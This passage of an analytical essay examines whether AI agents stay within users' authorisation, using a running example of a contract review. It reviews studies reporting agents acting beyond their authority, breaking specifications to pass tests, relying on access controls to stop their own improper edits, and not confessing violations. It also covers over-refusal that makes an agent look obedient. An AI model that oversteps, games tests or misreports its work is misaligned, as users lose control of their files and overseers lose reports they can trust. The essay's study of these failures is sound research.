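Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents stay within ordinary instructions. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their users' authorisation, then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of temptation to create 286 tasks. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. The agent could always finish the task without exceeding its authorisation, but the software did not prevent it from exceeding it.

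In 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs, the agent took an action that the researchers had listed in advance as unauthorised. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the 24 combinations of model, effort and program. Each task contained something that had previously led an agent to overstep, or a variation on it, so these rates do not describe everyday use. However, tasks without such a feature would reveal little about whether an agent keeps to its limits. The test also missed any overstepping that was not on the list, and its short tasks gave agents little time to drift from their instructions.

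If the contract review were as tempting as these tasks, the user should check even with the best combination. Its violation rate of 10.5 per cent is far above her break-even point of 2.2 per cent, and comparing the files would cost £10 and save her about £47 on average. The agents in this test gave no assurances, so these rates are the chance of a violation before the user takes any assurance into account.

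Of the runs in which the agent completed the task, 19.1 per cent also contained an unauthorised action, so a good result did not show that the agent had stayed within its authority. Overall, unauthorised actions were almost as common at high reasoning effort (19.1 per cent) as at low effort (19.3 per cent). Agents overstepped slightly less when the action would do direct harm (17.9 compared with 20.8 per cent), but this difference could be due to chance.

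In matched tasks, agents went wrong more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than when the task contained malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). This may be because developers have trained models to recognise attacks, and an ordinary problem such as a misspelt company name doesn't look like one.

Agents could also question a simulated user, who would refuse any unauthorised proposal. They did so before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs, and still overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs, compared with 21.6 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, agent program, effort and field of work. However, Zhang and colleagues did not randomly assign agents to ask, and agents may have asked more often when the limit was easy to notice.

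Unlike an assurance, a question lets the user decide before the agent acts, though questions can also annoy her. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' reports, counted 276 instances of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without permission and 81 of agents asking when they should have gone ahead. People may be more likely to report a deleted file than an unnecessary question, so the true ratio could be quite different.

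### How an assurance can fail without a lie

An agent can break an assurance without having meant to deceive anyone. Writing "I won't change anything" does not alter the permissions on the files. At most, it has the same effect as repeating the instruction.

Neither the games nor Zhang's study can test whether such a copy improves adherence, because every agent in the games made an announcement and Zhang's agents were not asked for one. Indirect evidence suggests that reminders help. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 attempted nothing forbidden rose from 31 to 73 per cent when it was instructed to check authorisation. But a developer wrote that instruction, and a model may give less weight to a reminder it wrote itself.

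The text can also disappear. When a job grows too long for the model to take in at once, the software replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit both the user's limit and the agent's promise to respect it. Yue believed her agent had lost her instruction about the inbox this way. If a limit had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each summary, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten.

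Tang and colleagues attributed 4.30 per cent of their episodes to lost context, and 36.49 per cent to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. Lost context may be more common than that. The logs record what the developer wrote, but not necessarily what was still in the model's context, and the two experts who labelled causes agreed only 65 per cent of the time. Most of the sessions were also short, with a median of three developer messages in code editors and five on the command line, and an agent that works for hours has more opportunities to lose an instruction.

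Sometimes the agent and the user mean different things by the same words. The researchers traced 15.36 per cent of episodes to vague or incomplete instructions, and agents sometimes mistook a question for a request. One developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent assumed that this was a mistake and changed the slides' proportions, although the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. A user in *Babysitting AI Agents* wanted only recommendations, but the agent began rewriting the text. Either agent could have promised to do only what the user asked and still made these changes, treating them as part of the request. A user could catch such a misunderstanding from a plan that lists the intended edits, but not from an assurance that repeats the user's own words.

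The task may also turn out to conflict with the limit. Suppose six of the forty contracts are in an old format that the agent can read only by converting the originals. It must then either leave the list incomplete or alter the files, a choice it didn't know about when it gave its assurance. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents tend to break safety rules when they cannot otherwise reach the goal. Better reasoning made this worse, because the models used it to justify violations. Zhang and colleagues found no overall effect of reasoning effort, but their tasks always left a permitted way to finish. Reasoning may help an agent find such a way if one exists, but otherwise help it excuse a violation.

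An agent may also rely on a safeguard that does not exist. Cartagena and Teixeira used a keyword search, a crude way to classify reasoning, to sort the runs in which agents attempted something forbidden. In 222 of 254 such runs, Claude appeared to recognise the risk in its reasoning before it went ahead. In one example, it listed reasons to refuse, then decided to use the tools and let the system's access controls stop anything improper. A user may therefore leave a folder open to editing because the agent has promised not to edit it, while the agent edits it because it assumes the software would block any edit the user objected to.

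### Comparing models

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the four models' average rates of unauthorised action ranged from 15.4 to 23.7 per cent. The rate also varied with the agent program used to run the model. On the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without authorisation in about 14 per cent of runs in two of the programs and 18.9 per cent in the third.

A model can also look obedient because it does very little. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted nothing forbidden in 80 per cent of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, compared with 21 to 33 per cent for the other five models. But it used no tools at all in 74 per cent of its runs. In runs where the agent used at least one tool, that rate was only 11 to 24 per cent across all six models, counting runs with no forbidden attempts. Refusing to act was often the right response to the requests in that study. But in the contract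 review, an agent that never opens the files will keep its promise not to edit them and still fail to list the renewal clauses.

All such comparisons depend on agents behaving in use as they do in tests. A model may be unusually careful when a task looks like a test, in which case the published violation rates are too low. It may instead treat an obviously artificial inbox as something nobody would miss, in which case the rates are too high. The user's firm can avoid this problem by keeping its own record of violations in ordinary work. That record will remain a fair guide as long as the contracts stay similar and the developer does not change the model.

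## Whether agents can predict their own adherence

A developer with thousands of past reviews can estimate how often an agent edits contracts it was told to leave alone. The user with the forty contracts has no such record. She could ask the agent, but it can state honest uncertainty about its conduct only if it has a usable estimate of that conduct. If it says "There is about a 2 per cent chance that I will alter a contract" without such an estimate, the forecast is no more informative than a promise.

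Researchers test such estimates in three main ways. The simplest is to ask a model what it would do in a situation and then put it in that situation. Another is to ask an agent, before each of many tasks, how likely it is to succeed, and compare its answers with the results. A model could do fairly well on either test using only general information about how AI assistants usually behave, so some researchers have an outside observer, usually another model, predict the same behaviour from the first model's past record. If the first model has information about itself that the observer lacks, its predictions should be more accurate than the observer's.

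### Early evidence of introspection

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found that models can sometimes predict their own behaviour. They asked models about their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of the answer would be. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time on new sets of prompts. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama could predict it, so the advantage did not come from one model being the better forecaster.

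Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out its next word, then uses it to answer the question about its output. That would explain why the models could not beat the simple guess on longer outputs, when asked how long a response would be or what they would call the main character of a story. A contract review takes far more steps than a story, and how it proceeds depends on files the agent has not yet opened.

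Models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour also disappeared in the test most like adherence, which was to predict whether a model would abandon its answer when a user said "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time.

### What models say they would do

Models predict their own refusals well when the case is clear. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, from harmless to plainly harmful, and then made the same requests in a fresh conversation. Accuracy ranged from 80.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For requests that a model refused only some of the time, however, accuracy was between 56 and 79 per cent. Correcting a typo in a contract is also a borderline case, so agents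 may be less accurate in predicting whether they would do it. GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating to 80 per cent of its wrong predictions. The study had no outside observer for comparison, so the good scores may show only that models know what AI assistants generally refuse.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, came closer to testing an assurance. They asked three models how they would handle pressure to break policy, then presented a workplace dilemma involving such pressure and pushed back on the model's choice. A separate model rated the stated commitment as strong in every run, yet after the pushback the models' final choice broke the policy in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs. Because the rating never varied, it could not help predict which runs those would be. Asking about the particular dilemma might have drawn more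 varied answers, but Kang and colleagues did not try this.

The gap can be much wider. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 200 written dilemmas each, with a choice between an honest option and a shortcut such as marking a failing test as skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut. It then worked as an agent on small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification, and it broke the specification to pass that test in 103 of 120 attempts (86 per cent). If the 200 answers had been a sample of its behaviour in such tasks, they would have ruled out a violation rate above about 1.5 per cent. Two Claude models also rejected every shortcut in the dilemmas but never broke the specification in 240 attempts, so the written answers did not distinguish the models that followed the specification from the one that usually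 broke it.

Conflicting instructions may partly explain GPT-5.6's behavior. Agents were told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. After Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification takes priority and that reporting the conflict is acceptable, none of seven models broke the specification in 280 attempts. The dilemmas had not described this conflict, so a model's answers to them could hardly predict how it would resolve the conflict. A user has the same problem when asking an agent to predict its adherence before it has opened the contracts.

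Models' stated preferences also predict their behaviour inconsistently. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that five leading models gave donation advice in line with their preferences and more often refused to recommend donations to recipients they liked less. On a question-answering test, two models did slightly better when the question concerned something they preferred, one did worse, and two showed no difference. On complex agent tasks, preferences had no detectable effect on performance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between seven models' preferences and their behaviour, even though the preferences were consistent enough that rankings fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4 per cent of their further choices.

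Broad self-descriptions are even worse predictors of behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) concludes that how models describe their traits is largely unrelated to how they behave. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), higher self-ratings on several traits were associated with less of the corresponding behaviour.

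There is some evidence that models can predict their own behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) borrows a method from research on people, in which a stated intention names an action, target, context and time. Such intentions substantially predicted models' behaviour when they were still visible in the conversation. This suggests that "I won't edit these forty files during this review" is a more reliable assurance than "I always follow instructions". But a visible statement can also influence the behaviour it describes, so the correlation may not reflect self-knowledge.

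### Self-knowledge or a theory of AI assistants

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the most thorough test of where self-predictions come from. They took nine existing evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to users, lying under pressure and breaking a policy, and measured how often each of twelve models showed the behaviour in different situations (three models are counted twice, with and without extended reasoning). They then compared several ways of predicting those rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the behaviour, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

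| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown that same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

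Given the same record, the outside observer predicted the model's behavior better than the model did, and the difference was statistically significant. Predictions were no less accurate when the question did not mention the model. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models answer from a general picture of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about such assistants. Leading models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves.

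Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general changed their answers in one way. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower. An agent that says "I would not" is therefore giving its answer for AI agents in general, adjusted in its own favour.

These results may be compatible with those of Binder and colleagues. A model may be able to compute the second character of its next answer, but no single computation contains a rate across hundreds of situations. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on such rates from the models' own records, the models got better at some narrow self-predictions. But the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they behaved before the training.

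The two evaluations of agents working under a policy matter most for the user with the contracts. In these, self-report correlated with conduct at 0.01 and 0.08. The observer with the record did little better, at −0.12 and 0.22, and the other models' average behaviour correlated at −0.09 and 0.38. None of these predictors could reliably identify which situations would lead a given agent to break policy. Long interactions are hard to forecast from their opening, and even the predictors with the exact test items could see only the opening.

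### Forecasts of success

There is much more evidence on whether agents can predict that they will finish a job. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models, all since superseded, 100 difficult programming tasks. At various stages, another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 per cent of the tasks, but copies reviewing its finished code estimated a 73 per cent chance of success on average. The figures were 22 and 77 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 27 and 61 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Before work began, Gemini's average estimate was 99 per cent.

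All three models separated successes from failures slightly better when forecasting beforehand than when reviewing the finished code, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing model's confidence. Telling the model to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence but did not remove it.

Models are also slow to learn from failure. In an experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models could accept or decline nine programming contracts in turn, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. Each model was capable of about half the tasks. On the ninth contract, with the earlier results in view, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. Their decisions were roughly sensible given these estimates, so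 the overestimates cost them money. Most models could, however, rank tasks by difficulty better than chance.

These findings about predicting task success can't simply be applied to predicting obedience. In Ozer and Nti's programming tasks, an agent could pass every test only by breaking the specification, so a correct prediction that it would pass them all implied that it would break the specification. An agent could also be overconfident that it will finish the list of renewal clauses but right that it will leave the files alone, or the reverse.

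There is little direct evidence on whether agents can forecast their own adherence. Kang and colleagues measured the strength of a commitment, Ozer and Nti measured a choice between options, and Gondil measured a yes-or-no prediction about refusals. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates, including rates of policy violation, but the results, described above, were poor. None of these studies asked an agent for the probability that it would respect a particular user's limit and then scored that forecast over many tasks.

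### Scoring a forecast of adherence

Such a study could use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the average of (*f* − *y*)² over all tasks, where *f* is the stated probability of adherence and *y* is 1 when the agent adheres and 0 when it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

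Suppose an agent says "99 per cent" before each of 100 reviews and leaves the contracts alone in 88 of them. Each clean review adds 0.01², or 0.0001, and each violation adds 0.99², or about 0.98. The score is

(88 × 0.0001 + 12 × 0.9801) / 100 ≈ 0.118

If it had said "88 per cent" every time, the score would have been

(88 × 0.0144 + 12 × 0.7744) / 100 ≈ 0.106

The difference of 0.012 is the square of the 11-point error in the first forecast. The remaining 0.106 comes from giving every task the same figure. If all 12 violations occurred among 20 folders with misspelt company names, an agent that forecast 40 per cent for those folders and 100 per cent for the other 80 would score 0.048. Lee and See call this ability to distinguish between tasks "resolution", and it would help the user see which folders to check.

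Forecasts of rare violations are much harder to score. If an agent adheres 99 per cent of the time, a forecast of 99 per cent has an expected score of 0.00990, and a forecast of 99.9 per cent has an almost identical 0.00998, even though it understates the risk tenfold. A hundred reviews would not reliably expose the error either, since an agent with a 1 per cent violation rate has a 37 per cent chance of getting through them without a violation. A tester would need about 3,000 reviews with no violations to support a claim of 99.9 per cent adherence at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

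The Brier score can also serve as a training signal. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent at each step with 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is its stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

This is highest when *c* equals *p*, so the agent does best by stating its true chance of success. In simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent succeeded as often as before. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

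Developers would need to take care when applying this method to adherence, because an agent has more control over whether it obeys than over whether it succeeds. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when *p* is either 0 or 1, so an agent that announces a violation and then commits it gets the best possible score for its forecast. Developers would therefore have to reward obedience separately.

### Reporting violations afterwards

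Developers have made more progress in training models to report honestly what they have already done. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can follow its main answer with a second report, listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. In training, a separate model rewards this "confession" only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore still keep the reward for its main answer and earn a separate one for reporting the cheating.

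In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. That figure appears to be a share of all responses, not of violations. If the model broke its instructions half the time, it failed to confess about 9 per cent of its violations, but if it broke them a tenth of the time, it failed to confess 44 per cent. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that models trained with a newer version of the method more often stated a violation outright where they had previously said they were unsure. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to flag misconduct as it happens.

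Such training could bring out much that models recognise but do not clearly report. When models broke the specification in Ozer and Nti's tasks, they recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97 per cent of 467 cases, but explained it clearly in their reports in only 30 per cent. Kimi K3 explained it clearly in 70 of its 83 cases, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of its 120.

However, an agent's honesty about what it has done is weak evidence that it can forecast what it will do. An agent writing a confession can review its actions, but a forecast concerns events that have not happened, in files the agent may not have read. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not notice its mistake. An agent that never notices the word processor updating a date field cannot confess to that violation or predict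 it. Confessions could still improve forecasts indirectly by helping the developer find violations to include in the agent's record.

### Taking the forecast from records

The alternative is to ignore the agent's self-assessment and base the forecast on how often the same model, in the same agent program, has broken similar limits on similar tasks. In Kaddour and colleagues' results, a standard statistical adjustment fitted to actual outcomes reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, while instructing the model to look for bugs reduced it only to 0.30. The adjustment corrects the average level of the forecasts but cannot make them better at identifying which tasks will fail.

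A useful record would need 134 clean reviews in a row to show that the violation rate is below the user's break-even point, or about 1,350 for the signed originals. A developer can run that many tests more easily than a law firm can, but its test folders may lack the firm's old file formats and misspelt names. Recordings of ordinary work would help, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) measures agents' tendencies from such recordings. According to Kang and colleagues' summary, it covers 345,000 runs by 80 models, whose behaviour correlated only weakly with their descriptions of themselves.

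Measuring adherence also requires deciding what counts as a violation, and another AI model may be a poor judge. In the study of 25 models, self-reports on one trait related to helpfulness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer relying on the AI judges would have thought the self-reports quite accurate. Comparing files avoids this problem for the contracts, but not for a limit such as "don't change the meaning".

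An agent's record also goes out of date when a company replaces the model behind it. Kang and colleagues gave their three models the same written persona, memories and rules, as a company might when making such a change. The violation rate was 2.9 per cent with Gemma and 6.2 per cent with GLM. Switching from Gemma to GLM would therefore more than double the rate and immediately make a forecast based on Gemma's record wrong, even though the stated commitment would be just as firm.

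Even with these faults, a record is the better starting point, because its errors shrink as tests accumulate and outsiders can inspect the tests. It is less clear what the agent's own prediction adds. When Blandfort and Pawar combined self-predictions with other models' behaviour, the combination did only about as well as the better source on each evaluation. The agent may be more useful for reporting facts about the task. Once it has opened the folder, it can report that six contracts are in a format it can read only by converting the originals, and the developer's records can show how often it has altered files in that situation.

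## How an agent should express uncertainty about its own adherence

Suppose a developer's records show that an agent alters the contract in 8 per cent of reviews like the one a user has requested. Depending on how the warning is worded, the user might check the files, ignore the warning or stop using the agent. Researchers have tested several ways for an AI system to express doubt about its answers, and a few ways for a robot to predict its own performance. None of these experiments tested expressions of doubt about whether a system would follow instructions, and people may respond to those differently than to doubt about whether it is right.

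### First-person hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the other three had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one of these three groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but". The third group, for comparison, saw the same answers without hedges.

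Participants agreed with the AI 80.9 per cent of the time when it did not hedge and 74.8 per cent when it hedged in the first person. First-person hedges also raised their accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 per cent, close to the 74.2 per cent scored by people who had no AI, but reduced their wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and those effects could be due to chance.

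It is less clear that the hedges made people check more. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked on the AI's sources or said they had searched the web. Within the first-person group, people reported searching for 34.1 per cent of hedged answers and 23.0 per cent of unhedged ones. But participants' reports of their own checking were not very reliable. Depending on the group, they said they had used the AI's links for 64 to 72 per cent of questions, while the software recorded a click for only 31 to 35 per cent.

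Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right. The hedges helped because the AI was so often wrong. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If those effects held for a better system, random hedging would reduce accuracy once the system was right more than about 74 per cent of the time. An agent that leaves the contracts alone in 92 per cent of reviews is well above that threshold, although a needless check costs its user only £10 and a missed violation costs her £500.

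An agent's wording can affect users' reliance on it more than the probability behind the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people in a trivia task relied on 88 per cent of answers that began "I'm sure it's", 68 per cent of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", and none that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". The paper's percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. The word "maybe" may also explain much of the drop to zero. Still, someone who is 99 per cent confident could truthfully say "I'm not completely sure", and if an agent that nearly always obeys said this about the contracts, the user might conclude that it was useless.

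### Confidence scores that take the place of checking

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded what people did as well as what they said. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model that was right half the time. Participants could follow links or search the web from the same page. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or text with uncertain words shaded red.

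Only the diagram detectably changed how much people checked, and it made them check less. People with the diagram searched the web for 24.7 per cent of questions, compared with 34.2 per cent for people shown no expression of uncertainty. They also clicked links for 31.8 per cent of questions, compared with 55.7 per cent. The paper gives lower click rates for this group elsewhere, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

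People who saw the diagram checked less, but their checks were better directed. They ran searches to check 33.9 per cent of the wrong answers and 15.7 per cent of the right ones, so most of the searches they skipped would probably have confirmed a correct answer. They accepted about 52 per cent of the wrong answers, the same as people who saw no uncertainty. As in Du's experiment with the drone photographs, less checking was not necessarily worse, but neither the diagram nor any of the other displays made people more accurate.

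The single score lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 4.09 out of 5, but didn't detectably change how often they agreed with the AI or checked it. The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent, but didn't detectably change how often people checked it. People may have assumed that the unshaded words were certified as correct.

The displays differed not only in level of detail but also in content, since the diagram set out arguments for and against the answer. Some participants may have felt that reading it was a form of checking. An agent that gave a separate chance of violation for each step of the contract review might have the same effect. The user could reasonably check less if those figures came from a good record, but she has little reason to check less if they are the agent's own estimates.

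### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a standing disclaimer with two more elaborate interventions in a trial with 400 people. Participants answered two reasoning questions from a law school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, a model now several generations old, and answered again. Some received the advice alone. Others received it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left for them to work out.

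The table covers cases in which the advice differed from a participant's first answer. For the jars, taking the advice means moving more than halfway towards it.

| What came with the advice | Took good advice, reasoning | Rejected bad advice, reasoning | Took good advice, jars | Rejected bad advice, jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 44% | 80% | 39% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 74% | 47% |
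| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 80% | 42% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% | 45% | 55% |

On the reasoning questions, highlighting and leaving out the answer each made people reject significantly more bad advice. Both also seem to have made people reject more good advice, though those increases could be due to chance. Leaving out the answer had the clearest drawbacks. In the jar task, it reduced the share of people who moved towards good advice at all from 91 to 67 per cent. Relative to their first attempt, people who received the incomplete advice also spent nearly twice as long on it as people who received the complete advice. Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

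The disclaimer did best: on the reasoning questions, people who saw it took good advice about 1.6 times as often as bad advice, compared with 1.2 times for those who saw the advice alone (p = 0.04). It brought no such improvement on the jar task, and with three devices, two tasks and several measures, one result at p = 0.04 is weak evidence. Bo and colleagues also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the disclaimer could only make them think again. Each person saw it four times, and Bo and colleagues expect such notices to lose their effect with long use.

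Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these studies, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In another study, they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task, but few researchers have tried them. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

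People may not act on a warning even when they understand it. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, had 130 people correct a program that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. They had 18 seconds for each set of 15 pictures, and a yellow border marked every mistake. For half of them, the mistakes were pictures of other animals, such as squirrels, which the instructions said the program could not classify. These people felt they understood the program better than those who saw mislabelled cats and dogs, but they corrected fewer of its mistakes. Everyone saw the yellow borders, so the experiment does not show whether the borders helped.

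### Robots that forecast their own performance

The closest test of an agent's forecast about itself comes from robotics. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters. They could let it drive itself or give up a few points to take the controls. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". The software based this report on 100 simulated runs of the same task for some participants and picked it at random for others.

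With the simulation-based reports, people lost significantly fewer robots than with no report, though they also abandoned more tasks. They drove the robot themselves more after a "bad" report and less after a "good" one. Their stated trust in the robot hardly changed, so a forecast can change how closely people control a machine without changing their opinion of it. But people also tended to follow random reports, so a false "good" report could make them less watchful as easily as a true one.

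The robot's useful forecasts came from repeated trials of the same task, and a developer could similarly base an agent's forecast on records of past reviews. The robot's forecasts predicted whether it could reach the goal. People could react differently to a robot that might drive somewhere its operator had forbidden, because they may forgive a lack of skill more readily than disobedience.

Conlon and colleagues warn that a forecast made before a long task can go out of date. Their later paper, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), addresses how to adjust a robot's autonomy when conditions change during a task. The forecast of an agent reviewing contracts can also go out of date if the agent finds six files that it can read only by converting the originals. It should tell the user before it converts them, regardless of what it said at the start.

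### Four answers about the contracts

When the user asks the agent to edit nothing, it could reply in any of these ways:

- **Bare promise:** "I won't change anything."
- **General hedge:** "I'll try not to change anything, but I can make mistakes, so please check my work."
- **Numerical forecast:** "There is about an 8 per cent chance that I will alter a contract."
- **Specific statement:** "I'll leave the contracts as they are. My access to this folder is read-only, but I can still edit the synchronised copy on the shared drive. My likeliest mistake is to open a file there and let the word processor update its date. The drive's list of recent changes will show any edit."

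The promise is easy to understand and may truthfully express the agent's intention, but as a prediction it is wrong in 8 reviews out of 100. A user who believes it and doesn't check loses £40 per review on average, compared with £14 if she always checks.

The general hedge is true of every agent, so it can't help her decide whether to check. Checking happens to be the right response in this example, but she would hear the same words if the files were duplicates worth £50 and a £10 check would be a waste of time. She would also still have to work out what to check and how.

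The forecast is true if the records support it, and it is the only one of the four that gives her *p* for the checking rule. To use it, she needs to know that her break-even point is 2.2 per cent, which few people would work out. The software could instead solve the rule for the loss. With an 8 per cent risk and a £10 check that catches 90 per cent of violations, checking is worthwhile if an altered contract would cost more than 10 / (0.08 × 0.9), or about £139. The software could then tell her, "If a changed contract would cost you more than £140, it is worth checking", which is easier to act on than a percentage.

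The specific statement takes longest to read, but the user can verify much of it. Its last sentence is probably the most valuable part because it reduces the time she needs for checking. If reading the list of changes takes £1 of her time and works as well as the full comparison, she can read it every time without worrying much about the exact risk. The statement could mislead her if the agent is wrong about its permissions, or if it directs her to the shared drive and the violation happens elsewhere. The suggested check should therefore cover every place the agent can edit.

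Of the four answers, the specific statement seems best, along with a forecast when the developer has a good record to base it on. The evidence is indirect, since no experiment described here compared these answers. If no enforced limit exists, the agent should say so: "Nothing prevents me from editing these files."

### One per cent, two hundred times

A forecast for one session can mislead someone who uses the agent every day. If each session has a 1 per cent chance of a violation, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 200 sessions is

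1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If an agent reports a 1 per cent chance of a violation in each session, a user who runs one session every working day for most of a year should expect about two violations. To keep the chance of any violation over that period below 5 per cent, the agent could commit a violation in no more than about 1 in 3,900 sessions.

Real sessions are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 1 per cent is an average across 100 users, one of whom has a folder that causes a violation in every session. Over 200 sessions each, that user will see 200 violations and the other 99 will see none. The 87 per cent figure would then be wrong for all of them, so a developer should find out whether violations cluster before publishing a cumulative figure.

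The user also needs the risk per session to decide whether to check today's work, and the cumulative risk to decide what access to give the agent. If each session has a 1 per cent chance of a violation that would cost £500, a £10 check is not worth making every time. But over 200 sessions, unchecked violations would cost £1,000 on average, so she should be willing to spend up to that much on setting up an enforced limit that prevents them all.

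### The case for plain commitments

Developers have good reasons to prefer a plain commitment. A user can act on "I won't change anything" immediately, and if the agent then edits a contract, it has clearly failed. If the agent instead forecasts an 8 per cent risk of changing something, one altered contract is consistent with that forecast, and a user who complains might be told that the agent had warned her.

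A forecast might make violations more likely. After writing that it may alter a contract, an agent could act as if the user had accepted the edit. This is speculation, but a developer could test it by randomly choosing which runs include a forecast.

Constant hedging can also drive people away. One of Kim's participants called the AI "very non-committal in its answers" and did not feel able to trust it. If candid agents lose customers to confident ones, users may be less informed overall. Users who stay with a candid agent may stop reading its warnings. Most people in Li's experiment apparently did not read a disclaimer they were shown once.

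These are good arguments against hedging before every task, but they are weaker against mentioning a particular risk when it arises. An agent that raises a concern only about the folder with old file formats interrupts the user once and tells her which review to check. If the agent is good at recognising risky folders, its silence about the others is also informative.

### The agent or the interface

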